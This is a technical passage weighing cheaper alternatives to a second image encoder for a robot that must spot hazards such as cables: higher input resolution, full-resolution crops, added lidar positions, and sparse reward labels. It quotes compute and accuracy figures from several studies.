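Higher resolution is the easiest alternative to compare with a second encoder, because both add computation. *CanViT* (2026) tested two sizes of DINOv3 on labelling the parts of a scene. At 256 pixels, the small one used 12.5 GFLOPs per image and scored 36.9, and the medium one used 47.2 GFLOPs and scored 40.6. At 512 pixels, the small one used 63.9 GFLOPs and scored 43.3. Running both sizes at 256 pixels would take 59.7 GFLOPs, nearly as much as the small one at 512. The study didn't test that pair, but the larger image doubles the cable's width in pixels, and two encoders from one family may well miss the same hazards.

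Processing crops from the original frame takes even less compute. A ViT-Large uses 123 GFLOPs on one shrunken image, and the small encoder could process 13 full-resolution crops with the same amount. If the robot can locate the doorway, two or three crops would probably be enough.

Adding another sensor can make planning much more accurate with little extra computation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, giving the full camera model the lidar positions of its patches reduced its average planning error from 0.668 to 0.573 metres, while the world model and planner needed only about 1% more computation. That figure doesn't include the price of the lidar, and a robot that already carries one should use it first.

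Labels add no computation per frame. In Pendharkar's small synthetic world, reward labels on 2% of transitions were enough to restore the patch that the encoder had dropped. Real cables are rarer than that patch, so the builder would have to stage them, then repeat the probes, calibration and joint-miss tests after retraining the encoder. For a few well-known hazards, this is still likely to cost less than running a large second encoder for the life of the robot. The second encoder is the better use of the budget when the hazards are clear in the image but too varied to list.
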